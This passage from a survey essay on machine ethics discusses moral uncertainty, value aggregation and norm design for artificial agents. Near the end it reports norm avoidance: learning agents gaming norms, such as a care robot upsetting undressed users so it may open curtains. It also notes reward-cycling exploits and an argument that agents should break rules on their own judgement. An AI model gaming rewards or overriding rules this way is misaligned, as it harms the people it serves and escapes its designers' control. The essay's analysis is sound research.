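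The other objection concerns the agent's own task, which Rodriguez-Soto's group treat as a value, *achievement*. They never rank it first, but it can rank above other moral values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) use a self-driving car whose values are safety, achievement and comfort, and find that the car's behaviour depends on how these are ranked. If achievement comes second, the car will give up any amount of the passengers' comfort to arrive sooner. Knoks and Slavkovik think achievement belongs to self-interest, so such an agent sometimes puts its own interests ahead of morality. They would prefer achievement to come last, as it does in the 2022 design.

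But "self-interest" is a misleading name for a task that an agent performs for somebody else. A car makes a trip for its passengers, one of whom may be on the way to hospital, and ranking a passenger's appointment above a smooth ride is not immoral. The objection is stronger where the task benefits the agent's owner at other people's expense.

### "It maximised the reward"

Knoks and Slavkovik object more generally that a single number can't represent more than one consideration. They compare smoking a cigarette with going for a run. Smoking is pleasant now but bad for your health, and running is the reverse. A single reward for each would record only the balance. With the earlier weights of 100 for the drowning child and 25 for the promise, a designer might score the rescue at 75. That number is enough to choose the rescue, but it doesn't show that you owe your friend an apology. Knoks and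 Slavkovik also doubt that we can always add up reasons of different kinds, such as harms and promises.

The theorem about weights shows that, in a finite environment, a single reward can produce the same choices as a strict order of separate values. An engineer who cares only about what the agent does can therefore use a single reward. The theorem doesn't cover priorities that vary from case to case, but a reward that depends on the state can capture many of those too.

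Building principles into rewards leaves out the explanation. Knoks and Slavkovik mention that reasons explain why someone ought to act, justify the act, and guide people in deciding. Saying that an agent maximised its reward does none of these. It is true of both the agent that bakes a cake and the one that kills three people, and it would still be true if the designer had put a minus sign in the wrong place in the reward.

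A designer can respond that the agent doesn't have to provide the justification. Bench-Capon would say that the humans who chose the reward should defend it, and they could reasonably start with "it maximised the reward, and here is why we chose that reward". This is enough when the designers anticipated the act. But learning agents are useful largely because they find strategies that nobody anticipated, and defending a reward function in general doesn't show that an unexpected way of maximising it was acceptable.

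The designer can also keep a record of the separate rewards after combining them for training. A RAWL·E agent computes the lowest well-being before and after every move, so it could easily report "I threw the berry, and the lowest well-being rose from 3 to 13". This is a real consideration, and Rawls can explain why it counts. Knoks and Slavkovik, who don't claim that their test should be decisive, would presumably welcome such a report. But the rise in well-being might not be why the agent threw the berry, because these agents also earn 0.5 for throwing one to anybody. One could test this by giving an agent a single berry and two neighbours, varying which neighbour is worse off, and seeing who gets the berry.

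## Choosing between principles and between people who disagree

Moral principles conflict, and an agent still has to act. A decision-maker may be unsure which principle is right, or several people may each feel sure and disagree. According to *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, these two situations have led to very different research programmes in philosophy. Philosophers of moral uncertainty ask how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true, while public reason liberals ask which rules we can justify to people who reasonably disagree with us.

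Choosing between principles and choosing between people who disagree often look the same mathematically. A weight of 0.6 on utilitarianism can mean that a designer is 60% confident in it, or that 60% of the gardeners accept it. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses the designer's confidence in a theory as a proxy for the share of people who accept it. However, if Ana is unsure between two theories and finds a fatal objection to one, she can drop it without anyone having a complaint, whereas Dev may well have a complaint if he believes the theory and the other three stop counting his view because *they* have found a fatal objection to it.

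### Averaging three principles

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, deal with conflicting principles by averaging the results of tests based on them. In their method, PriENE, each berry agent runs three tests after every action. The utilitarian test checks for a change in total well-being, the maximin test for a change in the lowest well-being, and the egalitarian test for a change in the total distance from the average. Each test produces a signal for better, worse or unchanged. The agent adds the average of the three signals to its ordinary reward, which Woodgate and Ajmeri treat as a fourth principle, egoism.

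In this version of the garden, each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. The researchers ran five societies for 1,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each:

| Society | Fewest berries | Total berries | Gini index of berries | Episode length | Most berries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 2.06 | 69.12 | 0.43 | 95.08 | 35.48 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 77.14 | 0.48 | 100.55 | 42.90 |
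| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 0.42 | 106.20 | 37.95 |
| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 65.82 | 0.38 | 94.83 | 29.28 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 78.64 | 0.37 | 106.85 | 35.00 |

Woodgate and Ajmeri highlight that PriENE agents were more equal than egalitarian agents, had a higher minimum than maximin agents and had a higher total than utilitarian agents. These comparisons are accurate, but each is with the society one would expect to do best on that measure. Egalitarian agents actually had the highest minimum and maximin agents had the highest total, so PriENE led only on equality, by 0.01. These are preliminary averages without significance tests, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

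The single-principle agents also did surprisingly badly by the standards of their own principles. Maximin agents barely improved on the egoists' minimum, and utilitarian agents collected fewer berries than maximin agents. This makes them weak baselines and suggests that the signals are a poor way to teach an agent a principle, whether or not one averages them.

PriENE still came first or second on four of the five measures, a decent result for a compromise. On the fifth, the most berries held by any one agent, it came fourth. Woodgate and Ajmeri treat a higher figure on that measure as better, though an egalitarian might disagree.

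### Vetoes, majorities and the size of a change

Woodgate and Ajmeri mention two other ways to combine the signals, which they didn't test. The result could be negative whenever any principle gives a negative signal, which amounts to a veto, or it could be whichever signal is most common. The rules differ on some simple moves between allocations, if we write +1 for better and −1 for worse:

| Move | Sum | Maximin | Equality | Average | Veto | Majority |
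|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, 4, 4) to (7, 7, 7, 5) | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1/3 | −1 | +1 |
| (7, 7, 7, 5) to (4, 4, 4, 4) | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| (7, 7, 7, 5) to (6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 5.2) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/3 | −1 | +1 |
| (7, 7, 7, 5) to (5.1, 5.1, 5.1, 5.1) | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1/3 | −1 | +1 |

If welfare and equality each carry a veto, a group cannot adopt a change that makes everyone better off but creates some inequality. It cannot reverse such a change either, so it is stuck wherever it starts. Almost any change is worse by some principle, so a veto suits principles that forbid grave wrongs much better than principles that rank outcomes.

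Averaging and majority voting get the first two moves right, but they can't distinguish the last two. In the third move, three people lose 0.1 points each and Dev gains 0.2. In the fourth, the same three lose 1.9 points each and Dev gains 0.1. Both moves get +1/3 because the signals record only the direction of a change.

An agent could exploit this by repeating a cycle of changes. If total well-being rises by 1, rises by 1 again and then falls by 2, a utilitarian agent receives rewards of +1, +1 and −1. Its net reward is +1, although total well-being is back where it started.

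One remedy is to use the size of each change, so that gains and losses around a circle cancel out. Someone then has to decide how to weigh the different measures against each other. In the fourth move, for example, the total falls by 5.6, the minimum rises by 0.1 and the distance from the average falls by 3.

### Expected choiceworthiness

The standard approach to moral uncertainty needs those exchange rates too. In the framework that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, proposed, a theory's score for an action is the action's *choiceworthiness*, and a person's confidence in the theory is their *credence*. The most common rule is to choose the action with the highest expected choiceworthiness,

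EC(a) = Σ c(t) × t(a),

where c(t) is the credence in theory t and t(a) is the theory's score for action a. This is how people ordinarily deal with uncertainty about facts. If you think a mushroom is probably safe but might be deadly, you don't eat it.

Szabo and Modgil apply the rule to a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The right room has an unconscious patient in it, and the left room contains insulin that may save many people if the blockade continues. Under utilitarianism, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under a deontological rule about people in immediate danger, the left room scores 0 and the right room scores 3. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the deontological rule, the left room gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2,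 so the robot saves the patient.

The robot's choice depends on the scale of the deontological scores, including the 3. If we divide them all by ten, they still rank the rooms in the same order, but the right room now gets 0.12 and the robot saves the insulin. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale. Comparing Ana's well-being with Ben's is similarly difficult, but both can eat berries, which gives us at least some shared basis for comparison.

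The lack of a common scale can also lead to fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision. Suppose a designer gives 1% credence to a theory on which any lie scores minus a million. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness will then avoid nearly every lie, even one that would save a life.

Ecoffet and Lehman concede that a common scale may be hard but not impossible to find. People seem to make such trade-offs, so researchers could ask experts for scores, or ask them what to do in various cases and infer the scores from their answers. Either way, the experts' own moral views would presumably shape the scores.

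### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman's alternative is to give each theory a say in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. They tried two ways of doing this in simulated trolley problems. One of these has three options:

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push a large man in front of the trolley | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 |
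| Do nothing and let it hit five people | −5 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley looks like a sensible compromise because it is nearly as good as pushing by utilitarian standards and nearly as good as doing nothing by deontological ones.

In *Nash voting*, the researchers train a separate learner for each theory and give all the learners the same budget of votes. Each learner can vote for or against any action, and the program weights its votes by the credence in its theory. Nash voting never chose the compromise, apart from minor artefacts of training. The learner whose theory had more credence put its whole budget on its preferred action, and the other couldn't outvote it.

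For the same reason, the number of people on the track made no difference in the classic trolley problem with two options. It made some difference when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row, because a learner then had a reason to save votes in case more was at stake in the second.

*Variance voting* prevents tactical voting. The program rescales each theory's scores so that they all vary equally, on average, across the situations the agent meets. It then weights the scores by credence and adds them up. It chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close, and it responded to the number of people at risk. But options that no theory favours can change its decisions.

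A simplified calculation, in which we rescale the scores within a single decision, shows how an option the agent would never choose can change what it does. Suppose utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6, and the choice is between diverting a trolley towards one person (utilitarian score −1, deontological −1) and letting it hit five (−5 and 0). After rescaling, the gap between the two options is the same size under both theories, so the theory with the larger credence determines the choice and the agent diverts the trolley. Now add a button that triggers doomsday, which Ecoffet and Lehman score at −300 and −10. Doomsday scores lowest under both theories, but the utilitarian scores now vary so widely that rescaling shrinks the gap between −1 and −5 to about 0.03, while the deontological gap shrinks only to about 0.22. As a result, the agent does nothing and the trolley hits the five people.

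A programmer could delete the doomsday button, since every theory ranks another option above it. Ecoffet and Lehman say it isn't obvious how to do this in more complicated cases.

Plain majority voting has a different problem, which the three principles in PriENE can illustrate:

| Allocation | Total | Lowest score | Distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9, 9, 3) | 30 | 3 | 9 |
| (14, 5, 5, 5) | 29 | 5 | 13.5 |
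| (4, 4, 4, 4) | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The allocation (9, 9, 9, 3) beats (14, 5, 5, 5) on total and equality, and (14, 5, 5, 5) beats (4, 4, 4, 4) on total and minimum. But (4, 4, 4, 4) beats (9, 9, 9, 3) on minimum and equality, so whichever allocation the agent picks, another beats it on a majority of the principles.

These problems are examples of Arrow's theorem, with theories in place of people. As Ecoffet and Lehman state it, a deterministic voting system can't satisfy all three of these conditions: no single theory always determines the choice, the system never picks an action when every theory ranks the same alternative above it (the Pareto condition), and adding an option never makes the system switch between two existing ones. Variance voting meets the Pareto condition but fails the one about added options. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, but don't prove, that Nash voting does the reverse.

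The theorem applies when we have only each theory's own ranking or scores. With a common scale, adding the weighted scores would meet all three conditions. Voting is therefore a way to choose without a common scale, and its failures result from not having one.

### A parliament of theories

Bostrom (2009) suggested, as a metaphor, imagining a parliament in which moral theories have delegates. Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the version they favour uses *proportional chances voting*, where an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

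This rule gives delegates a reason to bargain. Suppose utilitarians have 60 seats and deontologists 40 in the three-option trolley problem above. Under majority rule, the utilitarians would push the man. Under proportional chances, if everyone votes for their favourite, there is a 60% chance of pushing and a 40% chance of doing nothing. The expected utilitarian score is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (−5) = −2.6, and the expected deontological score is 0.6 × (−4) = −2.4. Diverting the trolley scores −2 for the utilitarians and −1 for the deontologists, so both sides do better by agreeing on it. Each side can see this from its own scores, without a common scale.

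Bargaining works less well when there are only two options and no other decisions to trade. Suppose 60 delegates for one theory mildly prefer an action that 40 delegates for another consider an atrocity. Proportional chances voting would give the action a 60% chance of being chosen, but most people who were 40% confident that something was an atrocity would avoid it.

The parliament metaphor also leaves a lot open, such as what threats delegates may make and what happens if talks fail. Newberry and Ord treat other approaches to moral uncertainty as parliaments with different rules. This helps in comparing them, but it means that someone who accepts the parliament still has to choose its rules.

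### When every theory prefers the other option

The credences so far have been fixed, but Szabo and Modgil think they should depend on the situation. The firefighting robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast that the blockade will continue is unreliable, and it should give utilitarianism less weight when judging the left room. Rules deserve less weight in situations that the people who wrote them didn't foresee, as when a ban on vehicles in a park would keep out an ambulance.

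Under one of the methods, the credence in utilitarianism falls from 0.6 to 0.2 for the left room and stays at 0.6 for the right. The left room's score drops from 0.6 to 0.2. This doesn't change what the robot does, since the right room was already ahead with 1.2.

Letting the credences differ between actions has a strange consequence, which Szabo and Modgil prove for a broad class of methods. The robot can choose an action that every theory ranks lower. In their example, the second theory is two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in normal circumstances and calculates consequences in unusual ones:

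| Theory | Credence for left | Score for left | Credence for right | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the room on the left, but the robot goes to the one on the right. Szabo and Modgil defend this choice as a version of Simpson's paradox. In the Berkeley example of the paradox, women had higher admission rates than men in individual departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

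The comparison seems to count against them. The figures for each department show whether Berkeley treated women unfairly, and here each theory's scores favour the left room. The right room wins only because most of its weight falls on a theory that gives high scores to everything. If we subtract 3 from both of that theory's scores, it still favours the left room by the same amount, but the left room now gets 1 and the right room gets 0. When a forecast is unreliable, it would be safer to reduce the theory's credence for the whole decision.

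### One compromise for many people

When the disagreement is between people, researchers often try to combine their value systems into one. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the value system that is closest to everybody's. If Rᵢ is the number that person i assigns to something, such as the importance of fairness, and wᵢ is that person's influence, the compromise is the number R that minimises

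[Σ wᵢ|Rᵢ − R|ᵖ]^(1/p).

In this method, called ℓp-regression, the designer chooses p. Suppose Ana gives fairness a weight of 0.1, Ben and Cho give it 0.2, and Dev gives it 0.9. If p = 1, the compromise is the median, 0.2, and Dev has no effect on it. If p = 2, it is the average, 0.35. As p goes to infinity, it approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights, 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian.

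They applied it to survey data from 34 European countries, using the share of people who call religion important as a country's preference for religiosity over permissiveness. A result above 0.5 means that religiosity comes first:

| p | Every country counts equally | Countries count by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

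With population weights, Europe's "consensus" switches from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. At p = ∞, the population weights disappear from the formula. The result, 0.58, depends only on Georgia (0.94) and Czechia (0.22) and is the midpoint between them.

Lera-Leri and colleagues link this egalitarian version to Rawls because it helps the "worst-off" member of society. But the worst-off member here is whoever disagrees most with the compromise, whereas Rawls was concerned with people who have the least. Raising p therefore shifts influence from a poor person with ordinary opinions to a rich person with very unusual ones.

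The extreme settings can also produce uninformative compromises. The researchers analysed the views of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality about energy policy. With p = ∞, all five values tied for importance. When the program calculated which values were relevant to each policy, no value came out as relevant to any policy with p = 1, and every value came out as exactly half relevant to every policy with p = ∞. The plain average was more informative. For example, it showed that 45% of residents thought leadership was relevant to the policy of having the municipality take the lead.

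Arrow's theorem doesn't directly rule out this method, because the method uses numbers instead of rankings and treats a given distance as equally important for everyone. That assumption is as questionable for opinions as it is for well-being. The method can also reward dishonesty. If Ben claims to give fairness no weight, the average falls from 0.35 to 0.3 and the midpoint from 0.5 to 0.45, both closer to the 0.2 he wants. With the median, he can't gain by exaggerating. The settings that protect people with unusual views therefore also reward people for pretending to have such views.

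### The same word for different values

In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) criticise ℓp-regression for combining values that people understand differently. Two people may both rank security first, although one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. If we average their judgements, security still ranks first, but guns may have no bearing on it. Abia and colleagues suggest splitting such a value in two, for instance into public and private security, or leaving it out when interpretations differ too much. They also propose choosing the value system whose *decisions* differ least from those that people's own value systems would support.

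Vamplew et al. outline a design that separates conflicts among one person's values from conflicts between people. The agent predicts how well a policy would serve each value, then uses each stakeholder's own priorities to estimate how satisfied that person would be. It combines these estimates with a formula such as the generalised Gini function, so stakeholders don't have to agree on a shared set of priorities. They knew of no existing system that did all this, and most available algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives.

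Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, allow several agreements instead of a single compromise. Each agent has a limit on how far it will move from its own value system. It repeatedly adjusts its values towards those of agents within that limit and drops any that end up outside it. Eventually the agents settle into groups, each with its own agreement. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also produce several value systems for one society, but learn them from people's choices.

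The results again depend on a setting. With data from 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation, the strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with a single member, and looser limits produced eight, three or one. When there were eight groups, one ranked becoming a major energy supplier as the best policy and another ranked it worst.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were substantially better off than under ℓp-regression. But the researchers measure how well off people are by how close the agreement is to their own values, so smaller groups will tend to do better, and groups of one would score perfectly without any agreement between people. They also set the limits on compromise from the distances between participants, without asking anyone how far they would compromise.

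Separate agreements are useful when each group can follow its own. Countries can have different divorce laws, and the researchers suggest that parts of a municipality could have different energy policies. Agents that share one water supply may not have that option.

### Who chooses the procedure?

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, and for fair procedures for choosing those principles. Gabriel thinks designers shouldn't try to find the one true moral theory and build it into machines, because even a designer who had found it would be imposing it on people who reasonably reject it. Lera-Leri and colleagues explain that he follows Rawls in holding that people can have reasonable but contrasting beliefs about values.

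Procedures embody moral choices too. In the European example, someone had to decide whether Georgia should count as much as Germany and whether to favour the majority or the outliers, and those decisions determined which value came first. Abia and colleagues call the choice of p a critical design decision. *A general approach for computing a consensus*, by Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodriguez-Aguilar, allows several values of p at once so that stakeholders can each bring their own, but someone still has to decide how to combine them.

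This reply shows that no procedure is neutral, but Gabriel's argument depends only on some procedures being fair. People who will never agree about religion may still agree that everyone's view should count, and people regularly accept election results they dislike. The argument is weaker when people disagree about the procedure as deeply as about the outcome.

Designers could ask people which compromises seem fair. *Intuitions of Compromise (2024)* compared such judgements with the utilitarian sum and the Nash product. When both formulas picked the same option, people mostly agreed with it. Language models other than GPT-4 agreed with it less often, so a model may not be a reliable substitute for asking people.

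A procedure can also be unfair because of how someone chose it. Abia and colleagues suggest that the organiser of a participatory budget, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, could use p = 1 to reduce the influence of a small group whose only goal is to undermine the process. The organiser may be right about the group, but an organiser who can choose the formula after seeing who holds which views can do the same to any inconvenient minority. It would be better to choose the formula before knowing this.

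It also matters who takes part. Paris's participatory budget is considered one of the most successful, and about 6.5% of the population took part in 2023. Some studies suggest that participants in such schemes tend to be wealthier than average. Citizens' assemblies and other forms of deliberation let people change their minds and find compromises that no formula would suggest. But they are slow, and Abia and colleagues warn that dominant speakers and pressure to agree can distort them.

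A designer can check how much depends on the choice of procedure by running several before anyone argues about which is right. When every European country counted equally, religiosity ranked first at every value of p that Lera-Leri and colleagues reported, so disagreement about p made no difference to that ranking. The ranking did depend on p when countries were weighted by population.

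## Setting norms for the whole system

A designer who wants nobody in the berry garden to starve could make a rule for the whole garden, such as "an agent with a full bag must throw a berry to any neighbour close to starving", instead of building maximin into every agent. Only the people who write the rule then need a moral theory, because the agents just have to follow it. This is also closer to what Rawls intended, since he proposed his principles for institutions rather than single acts.

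In *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, Chopra and Singh (2018) call the study of one agent's decisions "ethics in the small" and the study of the system around it "ethics in the large". Most researchers now call these micro ethics and macro ethics. Macro ethics is about judging how people govern a system. Woodgate and Ajmeri describe governance as stakeholders' attempts to promote outcomes and norms that reflect their values. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) distinguishes micro ethics, which is about how agents interact in light of norms, from macro ethics, which is about which norms the system should have.

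*Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) contrasts questions of micro ethics, such as whether a driverless car should swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five, with questions of macro ethics, such as how society should share the gains and losses from driverless cars. It adds that there may be no sharp cutoff between them. A regulation on when all cars must swerve seems to belong to both.

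Norms matter most to people who have no agent acting for them. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, give the example of transferring a patient. The nurse and the physician make the decisions. The patient has an interest in the result but usually no part in the process, and so has to rely on the norms if the staff are selfish.

### Who is at fault when Valjean steals?

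In Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals a loaf of bread to feed his sister's family. Stealing is wrong, but so is letting them starve. Chopra and Singh fault the society in the novel for leaving Valjean no acceptable option, and they don't judge Valjean himself.

This is good advice for a designer, who can often change the rules so that no agent faces a choice like Valjean's, but it doesn't help Valjean decide whether to take the bread.

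Chopra and Singh call a system ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, if its outcomes align with those values. Obeying the norms isn't enough. A car maker might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This breaks no norm if nobody thought to forbid it, but it still conflicts with the value of privacy.

Under this definition, whether a system is ethical also depends on whose values we use, so a garden of hoarders who value hoarding is ethical by their own standards.

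### Choosing norms by score

*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for choosing norms once someone has settled the values. It reuses the example of the agent that finds rubbish in its path, with civility and timeliness as the two values.

1. List the candidate norms. Here there are three: permit agents to kick aside rubbish that blocks their way, require them to clean up rubbish that blocks their way, or require them to clean up all the rubbish they see.
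2. Note which norms are incompatible and which are redundant. Permitting agents to kick rubbish is incompatible with requiring them to clean it up, and the third norm makes the second redundant. The designer can therefore enact at most one of the three.
3. For each value, score each action from −1 to 1, once for doing it and once for not doing it. For civility, cleaning up rubbish in the way gets 0.8, and not cleaning it up gets 0 because the rubbish isn't the agent's own. For timeliness, the scores are −0.5 and 0.5.
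4. Work out how far each norm promotes each value. For an obligation, subtract the score for not doing the action from the score for doing it, and halve the result. A prohibition gets the same number with the opposite sign. A permission gets some fraction of the obligation's number, which the designer chooses. In this example the fraction is 1.
5. Rank the values and turn the ranking into weights. The lowest value gets 1, and each higher value gets one more than all the values below it put together. Civility comes first here, so it gets 2 and timeliness gets 1.
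6. Multiply, add up, and choose the consistent set of norms with the highest total.

| Norm | Civility (weight 2) | Timeliness (weight 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit kicking rubbish out of the way | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Require cleaning up rubbish in the way | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Require cleaning up all rubbish in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |

The second norm is chosen. With hundreds of candidate norms, nobody could compare every possible set by hand, so Serramia and colleagues use standard optimisation software to decide which norms to include.

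The result is sensitive to the weights. The ranking establishes only that civility matters more than timeliness, and Serramia and colleagues say that there is no universal way to turn a ranking into numbers. If timeliness keeps a weight of 1, any civility weight above 1 fits the ranking, but the second norm is best only when that weight is between 1.25 and 5. Above 5, the best norm requires agents to clean up everything in sight. Between 1 and 1.25, all three totals are negative, so the best choice is to enact nothing.

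The scores matter just as much. If cleaning up everything scored −0.6 for timeliness instead of −1, the third norm would win with 0.4.

Another problem is that the total depends on how finely the designer divides the norms. Suppose the designer replaces "clean up rubbish in your way" with seven norms, one for each day of the week. These don't conflict or overlap, so the method can enact all seven, and their total is 2.1 instead of 0.3. The agents' duties haven't changed, but the seven norms together could now outscore a norm that previously scored higher than the original.

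Serramia and colleagues describe their approach as inherently utilitarian, and it does add up scores. But the scores rate an action, and the method doesn't assess what would happen if everyone followed the norm, which is what a rule consequentialist would assess.

### Scores from a survey

In the rubbish example, the scores are the designer's judgements. Serramia and colleagues also try taking scores from the 2017 European Values Study. They consider whether a country should permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and divorce when it is justified. The values are religion and permissiveness. As in Lera-Leri and colleagues' European example, the weight of religion is the share of respondents who call it important. The scores for religion come from those respondents' average answers, and the weight and scores for permissiveness come from the remaining respondents.

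| Country | Weight of religion | Adoption, score for religion | Adoption, score for permissiveness | Total for permitting adoption | Total for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 0.72 | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The method recommends that Sweden and the Czech Republic permit both and that Albania prohibit both. The weights hardly affect these recommendations. Both groups are favourable in Sweden and unfavourable in Albania, so any weights would give the same result there. The two Czech groups disagree about adoption, but the recommendation would change only if religion's weight were above about 0.57.

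Oddly, a value called permissiveness counts heavily against permitting something in Albania, because the researchers equate permissiveness with whatever the less religious respondents think. Each group's weight is its share of the respondents, so the total is just the average answer of everyone in the survey, as in an opinion poll, and the values make no difference to it.

A poll is a poor basis for prohibiting what a minority does, and nothing in the calculation protects the couples concerned. The question about adoption asked whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, not whether the law should allow them to adopt. Respondents can get that question wrong, because it is at least partly a question of fact. Serramia and colleagues present the case as an illustration and say that the general method would still work under different assumptions. That is true, but somebody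 would have to find better scores. Murukannaiah and colleagues doubt that surveys can provide them, because people's answers to hypothetical moral questions don't predict what they do in real life.

### When should a care robot open the curtains?

In *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) derive rules by discussion instead of scoring them. They call these SLEEC rules because the rules must respect social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. It has cameras and a voice, can monitor the user through a smart watch, and can work the lights and curtains.

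The process has five stages. First, the participants collect broad principles without ranking them. Sources include laws, professional codes, religious customs and the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven basic duties, such as keeping faith and not harming people. Second, engineers explain what the robot can do, and the group looks for a concrete proxy for each principle, such as consent for autonomy. They can then write preliminary rules. Third, they ask what each rule might put at risk. Lawyers point out duties such as data protection, and carers and users draw on their experience. Fourth, they look for conflicts between principles and try to settle them by adding exceptions. Fifth, they assess the amended rule and return to the third stage if it raises new concerns.

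One rule develops like this:

1. If the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. This respects the user's autonomy.
2. But if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. This protects privacy at the expense of autonomy, and being refused may upset the user.
3. But if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all. Preventing psychological harm now takes priority over privacy.

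In the final published rule, privacy outranks autonomy in one situation but not in the next, which a strict order of values can't express. The rule is also easy to read, so people can dispute any part of it.

Much about this rule is open to dispute. The privacy at stake belongs to the user, who is asking for the curtains to be open, and most of us would think that a competent adult can waive it. Under this rule, a user who asks calmly is refused unless they become very upset. A human carer would probably just ask whether the user was sure.

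Because the group works through one rule at a time, it can also miss how rules fit together. Another published rule has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone, unless they are on the third floor or above, but the rule about opening curtains has no such exception. On the tenth floor, the robot can therefore dress a person with the curtains open, but must refuse to open them if they are closed. Noticing that someone is distressed may also require emotion recognition, so the group needed another rule requiring the robot to tell the user about it.

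Townsend and colleagues don't expect to find every exception. They mention that the robot could safely open the curtains at night if the lights were off, and they suggest stopping when further refinement would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. They claim that discussion gives the resulting rules legitimacy, but not that it will settle every conflict.

Agents that learn may exploit exceptions to norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) combines a learning agent with advisers that argue about whether a norm applies, including whether some fact cancels an exception. Alcaraz also identified a problem called norm avoidance, in which agents learn to game the norms. A care robot rewarded for opening curtains, for instance, might learn to upset people who were undressed, because their distress would make opening the curtains permissible.

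### When to break a rule

No list of exceptions covers every case, so an agent that follows a rule may sometimes defeat the rule's purpose. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *When and How to Violate Norms* that agents must be able to break norms in such cases. They start with the example of a park that uses bollards to keep vehicles out. The bollards are meant to keep people in the park safe, but they also block the ambulance if someone there has a heart attack.

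Regimentation makes a forbidden action impossible, as the bollards do. The alternative, regulation, states the norm and leaves compliance to the agents. With a "no vehicles" sign instead of bollards, the ambulance could get through, but so could any driver who ignored the sign.

A driver in Britain must keep to the left, but often can't get past a parked car without crossing to the right. Bench-Capon and Modgil work through the options when something blocks the lane:

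| What you do | What else happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | | You hit the obstruction |
| Stop | | You are safe but make no progress |
| Cross to the right | An oncoming car keeps going | Head-on collision |
| Cross to the right | An oncoming car stops | You get past and delay the other driver |
| Cross to the right | Nothing is coming | You get past and nobody loses |
| Mount the pavement | | You may hit pedestrians |

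The norm exists to promote safety and progress. Obeying it here hinders at least progress, so the agent should consider breaking it. It then needs to compare ways of doing so, since crossing an empty road and driving along the pavement both break the norm, but only the first is sensible. An agent that knew only the norm couldn't tell which was sensible, so Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to reason about the values behind norms. They suggest ranking those values using court decisions and stories such as fables. They also want the ranking to be morally acceptable, which rules out placing your own pleasure above another person's life.

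Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that even an agent this capable needs norms, because they save us from having to think everything through each time. Norms also settle choices that values alone don't, such as whether to drive on the left or the right. Drivers need a rule so that they know what to expect of each other, and even a driver who crosses over depends on other people keeping to their side. Each agent that breaks the rule on its own judgement makes it a little less safe to assume that others will follow it.

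The agent's judgement may also be bad, which may be why the designer imposed the rule. This objection is strong where a mistake could kill someone, but weak on an empty road with a clear view. A designer could therefore let agents use their judgement when little can go wrong, and use regimentation for actions that are almost never justified and are disastrous when unjustified.

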